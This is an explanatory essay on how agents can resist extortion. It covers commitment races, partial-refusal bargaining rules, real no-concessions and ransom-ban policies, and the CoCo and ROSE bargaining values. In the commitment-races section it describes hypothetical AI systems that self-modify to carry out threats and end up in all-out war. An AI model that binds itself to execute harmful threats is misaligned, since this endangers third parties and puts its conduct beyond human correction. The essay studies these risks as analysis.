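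During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Each side thought the other was violating the normal state of affairs. Armstrong finds the same ambiguity about the default in a pay dispute. Suppose workers earned 100 last year, the firm now offers 90, and the best job elsewhere pays 80. The firm is extorting 10 from them if the default is last year's pay, but offering them a gain of 10 if the default is the other job. Workers who take last year's pay as the default and have sworn never to give in to extortion will turn down the 90 and end up with 80.

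Even blackmail with photographs can be hard to classify. A photographer who stalks an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is clearly a blackmailer. If the couple merely wandered into the background of another picture, he could say that suppressing it is a service and the fee is fair. That defense is less convincing if he often works where couples meet in secret because photographers who work elsewhere cannot make a living. Armstrong also notes that some boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default, so a just demand can meet the definition.

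A refuser might try to avoid the question of defaults by asking what the other side would do if it had nobody to influence. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments wants its money back and would do the same if no other borrower were watching, so its letter to the borrower is a warning rather than a threat. But a threatener can change what it would do by altering its own preferences, or by building a successor that really prefers to cause the harm, and then issue what looks like an honest warning.

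Readers of the essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* debated a version of this problem. If a driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Mikhail Samin, who wrote the essay, replied that a sensible agent swerves for natural boulders and ignores those that someone sent to make it swerve. The rule is clear, but to apply it the target has to find out how the other agent came to have its preferences, which the other agent has a reason to hide.

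Armstrong thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know it. A target that decides alone what counts as extortion may define it too broadly, in which case it will turn down good trades and start fights over reasonable requests, or too narrowly, in which case threateners will learn to phrase their threats as trades.

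### Racing to commit

The victim in the blackmail story is safe because the blackmailer adapts to her. But each side wants the other to adapt, so a threatener could instead decide to punish all targets who refuse, whatever it predicts they will do, and rely on them to foresee this and adapt.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless protecting their reputation is worth more. Whoever among them commits first has a great advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just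 done the same.

Which agent comes first in this race depends on how much each knew about the other's commitments when it made its own, rather than strictly on clock time. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have learned or thought very much, since anything they learn about a rival's commitments may weaken their position.

The worked example shows how threats can be carried out even when both sides choose sensibly. Suppose that half of all targets commit themselves to refuse, and that each of these has a 70 per cent chance of telling the threatener before the threatener makes its own commitment. The threatener leaves alone every target it has heard from. Only about 23 per cent of the others are committed, far below the 80 per cent needed to deter it, so it threatens them all. A target that commits has a 30 per cent chance of suffering 10 units of harm, an average loss of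 3, while one that does not commit loses 4, so committing is the better choice. As a result, 15 per cent of all encounters end in an executed threat. Threateners would stop threatening targets they had not heard from only if more than about 93 per cent of all targets had committed themselves.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about these matters and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight an all-out war even though neither meant to threaten anyone.

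Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI could make foolish commitments, because the pressure to commit early applies before an agent has become wise, so early systems may bind their wiser successors. He also argues that AI might carry out terrible threats even though people seldom do. An AI could give itself lifelong resolve by changing its code, which a person can't do at will, and others may find that commitment easier to believe. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

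Updateless agents can still face the problem, even though they can always act on the commitment they would have wanted to make. DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness would prevent careless commitments, such as those made by an agent that had not thought of some fair compromise. But two updateless agents may each choose to ignore the other's demand so that it cannot influence them, and then they are playing Chicken without responding to each other. In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid such influence by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the method could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

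None of this makes a collision likely. Kokotajlo is not sure the problem is big, and DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, though he finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

### Refusing part of the time

If two honest negotiators each strictly refuse anything below their own idea of a fair share, and their ideas differ by even a cent, they will never make a deal. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a softer rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A negotiator may accept an unfair bargain, but only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

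Suppose a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each 8. A negotiator who accepts 9 while the other side takes 14 does better than with no deal, but from then on anyone who can predict the negotiator will offer nothing better. Accepting 10 while the other side takes 11 is safe because it gives the other side no reason to make unfair offers, since it would have got 12 from the fair deal.

The 2013 proposal needs an intermediate bargain for the two sides to settle on, and a later version creates one by randomizing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies it to a well-known experiment in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If $5 each is fair and the proposer tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get from a fair split.

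| Amount offered | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder expects about | Share of people who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% |

The last column gives acceptance rates from an experiment that Yudkowsky cites. People accept an offer of $4 about as often as the rule does, but they reject lower offers far more often. This protects them from greedy proposers but gives up more money than necessary.

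The rule is less useful against pure threats, where the fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat and the threatener gains nothing. In the worked example, the target can concede just under 20 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable, which matches the 0.8 threshold for refusal. Against a stubborn threatener, this reduces the target's expected loss only from 10 to 8.8. If the threatener would lose 100 instead of 1 by following through, the target could concede about 96 per cent of the time and lose only 4.2 on average.

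Under this rule, deals can fail because the two sides disagree about what is fair, even when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose the proposer and the responder each sincerely believe that they deserve $6 of the $10. The proposer offers $4, and the responder, who thinks the proposer should get only $4, accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so about a third of their deals fail. If each believes that $5.50 is fair, 18 per cent of deals fail, and if each believes that $8 is fair, 75 per cent do. Honest people could tolerate an 18 per cent failure rate when failure means an unsold car, but it would be terrible when failure means a war. The rule also takes the fair split as given. The ROSE value, a later bargaining rule designed to resist threats, is one attempt to define it.

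Replying to the 2013 essay, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement in which each side receives what the other thinks it deserves. Two people who each claim $6 would get $4 apiece, losing $2 between them instead of the average of $3.33 they would lose under Yudkowsky's rule. But neither person's payoff would depend on how much they allowed the other, and another commenter objected that either could therefore cut the other's share on a whim. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more because it makes greedy claims slightly costly to the person making them.

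A proposer who can make repeated offers can exploit Yudkowsky's rule by first offering $1, which the responder accepts about 56 per cent of the time, and then offering an even split if the responder refuses. With this strategy, the proposer expects about $7.20 and the responder about $2.80. The responder can prevent this by refusing to reconsider after a rejection, but it then loses deals with proposers who had an honest reason to improve their offer.

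DiGiovanni's more fundamental objection is that partial refusal deters greed only in agents who adjust their demands to it, while the responder itself adopts the policy to avoid adjusting to anyone else. An agent that expects most others to give way may demand a large share anyway. It may even refuse to take part in the 2013 procedure, for fear that the other side will demand more once it knows that conflicting demands will no longer lead to a fight.

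## What happened when governments and firms refused to pay extortionists

Some governments have refused to bargain with kidnappers for more than fifty years, and a few now forbid public bodies to pay criminals who break into their computers. These policies are the closest thing to a large-scale test of committed refusal. The test is rough, because refusing governments differ from paying ones in many other ways and both kept much of what they did secret.

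### The American refusal to bargain

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this, the hostage-takers murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's commitment came too late to deter the attackers, but it became standing policy, and officials have since defended it mainly as a deterrent.

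*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, found little sign that the policy deters kidnappers. The database it used lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, including 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. The average of about eight cases a year is too few to support a firm conclusion. According to Jenkins, some kidnappers have not heard of the policy or do not believe it. Others want something they can get even if nobody pays, since holding a hostage brings publicity, embarrasses a government and can protect a group from bombing.

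New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad from 2001 onwards. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. France often paid ransoms and Britain refused, yet kidnappers took almost the same number of French and British hostages, and the two countries have about the same population. This comparison is limited because nobody knows how many citizens of each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. The American total is even less useful for comparison, since the United States has nearly five times as many people as France.

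The main evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They modelled the rate of kidnappings for three groups of countries, let that rate shift at dates the data suggested, and estimated how it responded when terrorists won concessions. In 2001–2013, such successes led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group. For 1978–2013 the range was 26 to 57 per cent. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions:

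| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two rows overlap heavily because eight of the ten paying countries belong to the EU, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. The gap between refusing and paying is also narrower than those labels make it seem. By the formula in the previous section, a refusal rate of 89 per cent deters kidnappers only if their gain from a concession would be less than about eight times their loss from a failed threat. Kidnappers hoping for a million-dollar ransom might have thought Americans worth taking even at those odds.

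Jenkins suggests another explanation for the European figures. Al-Qaeda was active in former French North Africa, where it could kidnap continental Europeans more easily than Americans or Britons. More kidnapping there would have raised both the number of Europeans taken and the number of ransoms paid, even if neither caused the other.

The two sets of findings may still be compatible, because ransoms could encourage kidnapping in general while kidnappers take whichever Westerner they can catch. Good Authority, a political science site, cites a study suggesting that private ransoms led jihadist groups to kidnap more Westerners. If kidnappers don't choose victims by nationality, a country that refuses to pay makes everyone slightly safer, but only its own hostages suffer for the refusal.

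### What happened to the hostages

American and British hostages, whose governments refused to pay, seem to have fared much worse than others. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. Of its four American hostages there, it murdered three and the fourth died in captivity. Jenkins also cites *Held Hostage*, a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton for the US military academy at West Point, in which jihadist groups executed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners.

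Policy can't explain the whole difference, because these groups had their own reasons for killing Americans. But they were also hostile to France, and they released French hostages far more often. France took a harder line in 2010, attempting more rescues and paying fewer ransoms, though it never stopped paying altogether. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 occurred during or after the failed rescue that began this policy. Such deaths are to be expected when a target refuses more often but not often enough to deter kidnappers.

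The estimates of deterrence and deaths come from different sets of cases, so combining them serves only as an illustration. Suppose kidnappers take 100 Americans if Washington refuses to pay and 187, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, if it pays. At an execution rate of 47 per cent, refusal leads to 47 murders. If paying lowered the rate for Americans to the 12 per cent for other Westerners, it would lead to about 22 murders. In this example, refusal saves hostages' lives only if jihadists would kill more than a quarter of their American hostages even when Washington paid. Given how much those groups hated the United States, that is quite possible.

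The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins notes that Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could raise more than that from a single kidnapping.

### Other targets and secret payments

Argentina's guerrillas earned so much because they switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping corporate executives when the government took a hard line in the early 1970s. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but it also led the kidnappers to target people whose employers would pay.

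Brazil, by contrast, released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss in 1970. Uruguay's government refused to make concessions, but kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, whatever their policy on concessions. Jenkins attributes this mainly to governments destroying the groups responsible, often by brutal means. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet kidnapping stayed rare because the police usually caught the kidnappers.

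Governments that vowed not to make concessions sometimes made them anyway. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would press its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The kidnappers released some hostages but seized more people to trade. In other cases someone else made the concession. After hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon in 1985, the United States promised only not to retaliate against Lebanon, but Israel released 700 prisoners once the last hostages were free. Anyone who judged by these events rather than by official statements had good reason to think that taking Americans hostage could still win concessions.

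### Italy freezes the families' money

In March 1991 Italy tried to prevent ransom payments with a law that required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives, the people most tempted to pay. This resembles giving one's money to a trustee with orders never to pay a ransom, except that the state imposed the commitment on families who did not want it.

Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) uses a database of 688 cases from 1968 to 2012, with 511 between 1974 and 1984, 102 in the following ten years, and very few after that. Most of the fall came before the law, which Barbieri and Mete, who concentrate on the Calabrian mafia, call a weak explanation. They give more weight to political pressure on the government, which led to tougher policing and prison terms, and some weight to the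 attractions of the drugs trade. Their account of the final years relies heavily on one case, and they concede that records of any secret state payments are unlikely to be seen.

Kidnappers held a young man named Cesare Casella for 743 days from January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded two billion more. A magistrate then froze the family's bank accounts, which the law allowed but did not require until 1991. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after that change. They also think that officials stayed in secret contact with kidnappers while government spokesmen were announcing a ban on such contact.

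The economists Vannini, Detotto and McCannon are more favourable to such laws. Their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) says that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may also affect how long hostages are held and how many die. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examined how long 134 victims in Sardinia were held between 1960 and 2010, but did not test whether the law made kidnapping less frequent. In the main model, the law had no significant effect on the length of captivity. When the economists allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, the law appeared to shorten them.

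Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. Some lasted a few days at most, perhaps because both sides wanted to settle before the authorities could freeze anything. The rest lasted about 200 days on average, perhaps because families needed longer to raise money secretly. Detotto and colleagues warn that their data may miss some of the shortest kidnappings, because families did not always report them. They also left out 28 kidnappings that ended in death, so their results cannot show whether the freeze caused any deaths.

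Changes in punishment make the Italian deaths even harder to interpret. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, found that hostages died more often after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the additional punishment for murdering a hostage.

### Bans on paying for stolen or locked data

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. North Carolina was the first American state to ban public bodies from paying. Its ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university. Florida soon followed with a ban that excludes educational institutions, according to StateScoop.

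In The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official argued that the state's ban takes the decision away from the victim and gives criminals less reason to attack. That is a prediction rather than a measured result, and experts who spoke to Government Technology doubted that bans would reduce attacks. A state task force that includes the National Guard helps victims restore services on site, though this can take weeks. This help reduces the harm from refusing to pay, which makes a refusal more believable.

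These laws have gaps that attackers could exploit. The North Carolina ban applies to payments for encrypted data, but CPO Magazine found it unclear whether it also covers extortion over stolen data. If it doesn't, attackers can skip the encryption and threaten to publish the files instead. Hunton's *North Carolina becomes first state to prohibit public entities from paying ransoms* describes a bill, passed by Pennsylvania's Senate, that would let the governor authorise payments in an emergency. This exception is humane, but it gives attackers a reason to cause emergencies.

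Britain plans a wider ban. On 3 December 2026, the government announced that schools, councils and hospitals would no longer be allowed to pay ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure, and the government still has to put it into law (Martin, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, 2026).

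Officials had earlier hoped to make every victim report attacks and obtain a licence before paying. They have dropped the licence, and only medium and large organisations will have to report. Those organisations must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, but need not disclose a payment until after making it. Small firms will be able to pay without telling anyone. Without the licence requirement, most private companies will remain free to pay, and criminals who learn that hospitals cannot pay may target those companies instead, as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives.

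To measure whether a ban works, the government would need to know how many attacks take place, including those that victims don't report. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the government still lacks a comprehensive picture. Estimates of how many victims pay have the same gap, since those who pay in secret are the least likely to be counted. The reporting rules may also make the trend misleading at first, because if more victims come forward, recorded attacks could rise even while the true number falls.

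### What would differ for agents that can verify commitments

Some of these failures depended on secrecy. If kidnappers could have read Washington's commitment the way one program can read another's code, the sale of arms to Iran would have been either impossible or visible in advance. But a verifiable commitment covers only the agent that makes it. American families, employers and friendly governments sometimes paid when Washington did not, so someone threatening a committed agent would also want to know whether that agent's allies might pay.

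Verification would not help against threateners who gain from the harm itself. ISIS used its murders to attract recruits and to put pressure on the other governments whose citizens it held. The deterrence formula holds only if carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off. No rate of refusal is high enough to deter a threatener who gains from doing so. Agents with directly opposed values might gain in this way, since each could welcome what the other most wants to avoid.

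In most of these cases, the people who suffered from the policy had not chosen it. Governments found refusal easy to announce but hard to maintain once the public knew who the victims were. Casella's mother chained herself up in a Calabrian town square, and the pictures embarrassed the government. An AI system that bargains for someone else might not be subject to this pressure, which would make its refusals more reliable. It might also give too little weight to the harm, especially harm to third parties.

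In the recorded kidnapping cases, catching the kidnappers worked better than any other measure, but it required police or soldiers stronger than the criminals. Independent agents of roughly equal power would have no police above them, although several might join forces to punish one that made threats. This supports having some power that can overrule threateners, but not necessarily a single controller, because the states that broke up the kidnapping gangs still had rivals of their own.

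## Bargaining rules that give no reward for the power to harm

A target that refuses to give in to threats still has to decide which deals to accept. Bargaining theorists have formulas for a fair split, but the standard ones give a larger share to whoever can do more harm. Some newer proposals try to remove that reward, so that nobody gains by building a weapon they never meant to use.

### Why the standard theory rewards threats

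John Nash's original bargaining solution treats the disagreement point as fixed and picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended this to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each side first declares what it will do if talks fail, and the two declarations set the disagreement point. The parties then choose an efficient outcome and share the gains, so neither threat is carried out, but the threats affect how much each side gets.

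The arithmetic is simple if the parties can pay each other and value money equally, because they then split the gains in half. Let s be the largest total they can earn together, and let their threats leave Alice with t_A and Bob with t_B if talks fail. Alice receives

t_A + (s − t_A − t_B)/2 = s/2 + (t_A − t_B)/2.

Lowering Bob's fallback by a dollar is therefore worth 50 cents to Alice, as much as raising her own by a dollar. Each side chooses its threat to shift the gap between the fallbacks in its own favour. This is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game with finitely many options has a value d, the largest average gap that Alice can guarantee whatever Bob does. Alice gets s/2 + d/2 and Bob gets s/2 − d/2.

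Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, call this pair of payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They split any two-player game into a team game, in which both players get the average of their payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each player gets half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. The players carry out the best plan in the team game. They solve the zero-sum game without playing it, to work out who should pay whom.

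Their later paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), applies the formula to two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and if they pick the same place they share its customers equally. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when the $3 vendor takes the beach and the other takes the airport. The $3 vendor can guarantee earning at least $200 more than the other, so the formula gives them $440 and $240. To reach this split, the vendor at the beach pays the other $160.

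This seems a reasonable way to settle a dispute between vendors, but it also rewards the power to harm. Suppose Alice and Bob have 5 units each, and Alice gains a button that would take 1 unit from her and 10 from Bob if she pressed it. The largest total is still 10, since she doesn't need to press it. But she can now force a gap of 4 − (−5) = 9 between their payoffs, so the CoCo value gives her 9.5 and leaves Bob with 0.5. If the button took 1,000 units from Bob, she would get 504.5, and Bob would owe her almost 500. The same formula would have let the threatener in the first worked example demand 4.5 units instead of 4.

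If Alice and Bob can each build such a button for 2 units, both will. Alice would have 7.5 if she alone built one, and only 0.5 if Bob alone did. When both have buttons, neither has an advantage, so each gets 5 again but has wasted 2 on a button.

The CoCo value does ignore some threats. If pressing the button lowered Alice's payoff by 11 and Bob's by 10, it would put her further behind him, so she would gain nothing by owning it.

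Choosing a different standard theory would not help Bob. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that all the major solutions in which the parties choose their threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, are the same for two players who can pay each other. The result also has more than one justification. Nash (1950), in an earlier RAND paper with the same title as the 1953 article, derived a solution both from general axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthened the justification for the 1953 model by formalising a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued.

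### What spoilers are worth

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the value to any number of players and uses it to estimate what a position is worth to someone who can obstruct others. Its real-world examples include a small lender who blocks a debt restructuring and a municipal employee who can hold up building permits.

Suppose a large population can produce nothing without a regulator's approval. Under the formula, the regulator's position is worth a quarter of the population's output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent of output, and if ten must all approve, about 82 per cent. As the number of people with a veto grows, their combined share approaches the whole output. But if approval from either of two regulators is enough, their combined share is only about 8 per cent, because the population can play one off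 against the other.

Penalties reduce these figures quickly. If a regulator that refuses approval faces a penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty of half the lost output cuts a single regulator's share from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Kohlberg and Neyman offer the value as a way to assess how strong the temptation to extort is and which laws might weaken it. They do not recommend giving spoilers this much. But the value is discouraging as a prediction about a multipolar future. If many agents could each ruin everything, and all of them bargained by the standard theory, the agents with nothing to offer except restraint would end up with most of the resources.

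### Which assumption to drop

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The players' shares add up to the largest available total.
- A player who comes out ahead in every possible outcome gets the larger share.
- A fixed bonus paid to a player in every outcome raises that player's share by the same amount.
- An option that merely mixes existing options at random changes nothing.
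- A player who gains an option never gets a smaller share as a result.

A rule that gives Alice nothing for her button must break at least one of them. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the last must be dropped, and uses the game of Chicken to show why. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If someone fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time. Having more options has, unsurprisingly, made the driver worse off.

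The same reasoning applies to weapons. Bob might concede a great deal to placate someone whose nature compelled them to press the button, but that gives him no reason to concede anything to Alice, who can choose not to press it.

Kalai and Kalai defend the condition from an arbiter's point of view. An arbiter wants the players to reveal everything they can do, since some of it may increase their total payoff, and so should not punish them for revealing it. This is a good reason when the options are ways to produce more, but an arbiter who also applies it to ways to destroy encourages people to invent more of them.

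One alternative is to keep the equal split of gains but start from a fallback that both sides would actually carry out. Alice says that she will press the button if talks fail, but by then she would have no reason to. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, or disagreement point. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that neither side would want to abandon if the other kept to it. Here the fallback is 5 for each side, so Alice gains nothing from having the button.

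But a game may have many such equilibria, so the parties would have to bargain over which to use. A commenter on the essay added that agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before talks began, to get a more favourable equilibrium. The commenter also doubted that the harsher fallback is absurd, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may sincerely commit to it.

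Another simple fix is to assume that, without a deal, each side would do what is best for itself, and to split the gains from there. This makes the result depend on tiny differences in preferences. Suppose Alice can choose X, worth 5 to her and nothing to Bob, or Y, worth 4.99 to her and 100 to him. On her own she would choose X, so Bob has to share his gains from Y with her, and she ends up with about 55. If Y were worth 5.01 to her, she would choose it anyway and get only 5.01, so valuing Y by 0.02 more would leave her about 50 worse off.

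### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a different rule, the ROSE value, after listing ten properties that a good solution might have. These include most of Kalai and Kalai's conditions, and three are especially relevant here. Small changes in what people want should change the result only slightly. No player should get less than they could guarantee alone. The third property, which Diffractor calls threat resistance, is that nobody's share should change if every player receives buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without lowering the presser's own, however powerful the buttons are. No rule can have all ten properties, because some of them together imply the CoCo value.

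In the simplest case, Alice can act and Bob can only pay her. Under ROSE, Alice gets the most she could have gotten by acting alone. Bob pays her just enough to choose the action with the largest total and keeps the rest. In the button example, Alice already has her best outcome, 5, so Bob pays nothing. In the example with X and Y, he pays her a cent to choose Y.

For this case, Diffractor proved that no other rule satisfies five of the properties. The proof starts from a game in which Alice can choose either a special option that produces exactly the ROSE payoffs or any of her ordinary actions that leave Bob at least as well off. She can guarantee her ROSE payoff, and nothing she can do leaves Bob with less than his, so an efficient rule must give them exactly those payoffs. Diffractor then gives Alice the power to destroy any amount of either player's payoff. By threat resistance, the rule's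 payoffs stay the same. Next, he restores her remaining actions. Each leads to a result she could already produce by using the special option and then destroying something, so the payoffs again stay the same. Finally, he removes the special option and the power to destroy. Losing options can't raise Alice's share, and she can still guarantee the same amount by doing what she likes best. Her share therefore stays the same, and so does Bob's.

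When both players can act, the result depends on who can commit first. Diffractor calls this having the initiative. Suppose Alice has it. She fixes her own strategy and treats Bob as someone who will simply do whatever is best for himself in response. She then offers to pay him the minimum needed to choose the response with the largest total instead. The most she can extract this way is

S_A = max over Alice's strategies of [max over Bob's responses of (U_A + U_B) − max over Bob's responses of U_B],

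where U_A and U_B are their payoffs. Bob then offers to guarantee her S_A if they both switch to the best joint plan, and he keeps everything above it. This is an initiative game. The players are equally likely to have the initiative, so if M is the largest possible total, their average payoffs are

Alice: M/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2
Bob: M/2 + (S_B − S_A)/2.

Strategies may be random, in which case the second player learns the odds but not the result. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction.

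The formula resembles the CoCo value, except that it compares what each player can extract instead of how far each can get ahead of the other. Suppose Alice commits to pressing a button that costs her nothing and costs Bob 10. Both terms inside the brackets fall by 10, because the button reduces the total and Bob's best response equally. Their difference stays the same, so Alice can extract no more than before. Diffractor proves this for any number of players and for buttons of any strength. In the original example, pressing the button would also cost Alice 1, so S_A is still highest when she doesn't press it. S_A and S_B are both 5, and each player gets 5.

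| Situation | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob have 5 each | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Alice's button costs her 1 and Bob 10 | 9.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 5 |
| Alice's button costs her 1 and Bob 1,000 | 504.5 and −494.5 | 5 and 5 |
| Pressing the button gives Alice 1 and costs Bob 10 | 10.5 and −0.5 | 6 and 4 |
| Hot-dog vendors | 440 and 240 | 560 and 120 |
| A favour that costs the helper 1 and gives the other person 101 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 100 |

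### What honest traders lose

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of the rule. ROSE shifts a lot of money in them even though nobody makes a threat. Kalai and Kalai use the favour as an example of ordinary cooperation. They think the natural outcome is a payment of $51, which leaves each person $50 better off, and they say experiments support this. Under ROSE, the helper gets back the $1 and perhaps a cent more.

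One of Diffractor's readers illustrated the same objection with a baker who has already baked some bread and can either hand it over or throw it away. ROSE sets the price at one cent, and the reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit. If the baker phones the customer first and explains that the ingredients cost $1, the price rises to $1.01. If the customer has only an even chance of wanting the bread, she can agree to pay $2.02 if she turns out to want it. The baker recovers the cost in each case but earns almost nothing for the work.

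This happens because ROSE gives a player no reward for refusing to do something they would lose nothing by doing, whether that is leaving a button alone or handing over a loaf. The same feature protects Bob from the button. A CoCo bargainer collects half the benefit in both cases. Most people would treat the two cases differently, because they think Bob is entitled to be left unharmed but not to free bread. The ROSE formula contains no information about entitlements. It avoids having to choose a default for each dispute, but only by treating a seller who holds out for a good price much like an extortionist.

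The result also depends on how one describes the situation. If a sale requires both sides to agree on a price, ROSE splits the gain equally. A seller who values an object at $5 and a buyer who values it at $13 would settle on $9. The baker does badly because, in the reader's description, he can only decide whether to hand over the bread and can't hold out for a price.

### Threats that still work

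Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant instead of threat-proof because it blocks only harm that falls on the target whatever the target does, and a threat usually depends on the target's response. Suppose Bob can choose X, which gives Alice 2 and Bob 8, or Y, which gives Alice 6 and Bob 2. Alice can only make payments, and ROSE gives them 2 and 8. She then invents a trap that reduces Bob's payoff by 100 if he chooses X but not if he chooses Y. If Alice has the initiative, she can set the trap, which makes Y Bob's best response, so she can claim 6. If Bob has the initiative, she still gets 2. Her average rises from 2 to 4, and his falls from 8 to 6.

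Alice would gain nothing more by making the trap a thousand times worse. A player with the initiative can never claim more than their best outcome in the original game, which for Alice is 6. Threats are rewarded only in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not to the harm. This is an improvement for targets who worry about unlimited harm, but it still leaves Alice with a reason to build traps.

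ROSE also requires paying a threatener who really wants to cause harm. In the fourth row of the table, Alice gains 1 unit from pressing the button, and Bob pays her exactly 1 unit to refrain. If she could change her preferences so that pressing gave her 9, Bob would have to pay her 9 and would end up with −4. She could get the same payment by pretending to have those preferences, unless Bob can check what she wants. Kalai and Kalai extended the CoCo value to players with private information, but their method needs some way to assess abilities or payoffs. Diffractor lists a similar extension of ROSE as an open question.

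In a comment, Diffractor described a possible replacement that would stop conditional threats, but then found that it failed too. A further version "provably evades" the problem, according to the same comment, but still needed a lot of work. As of December 2024, Diffractor's later posts were mainly about updateless decision theory and robust optimisation.

### More than two players, and no common currency

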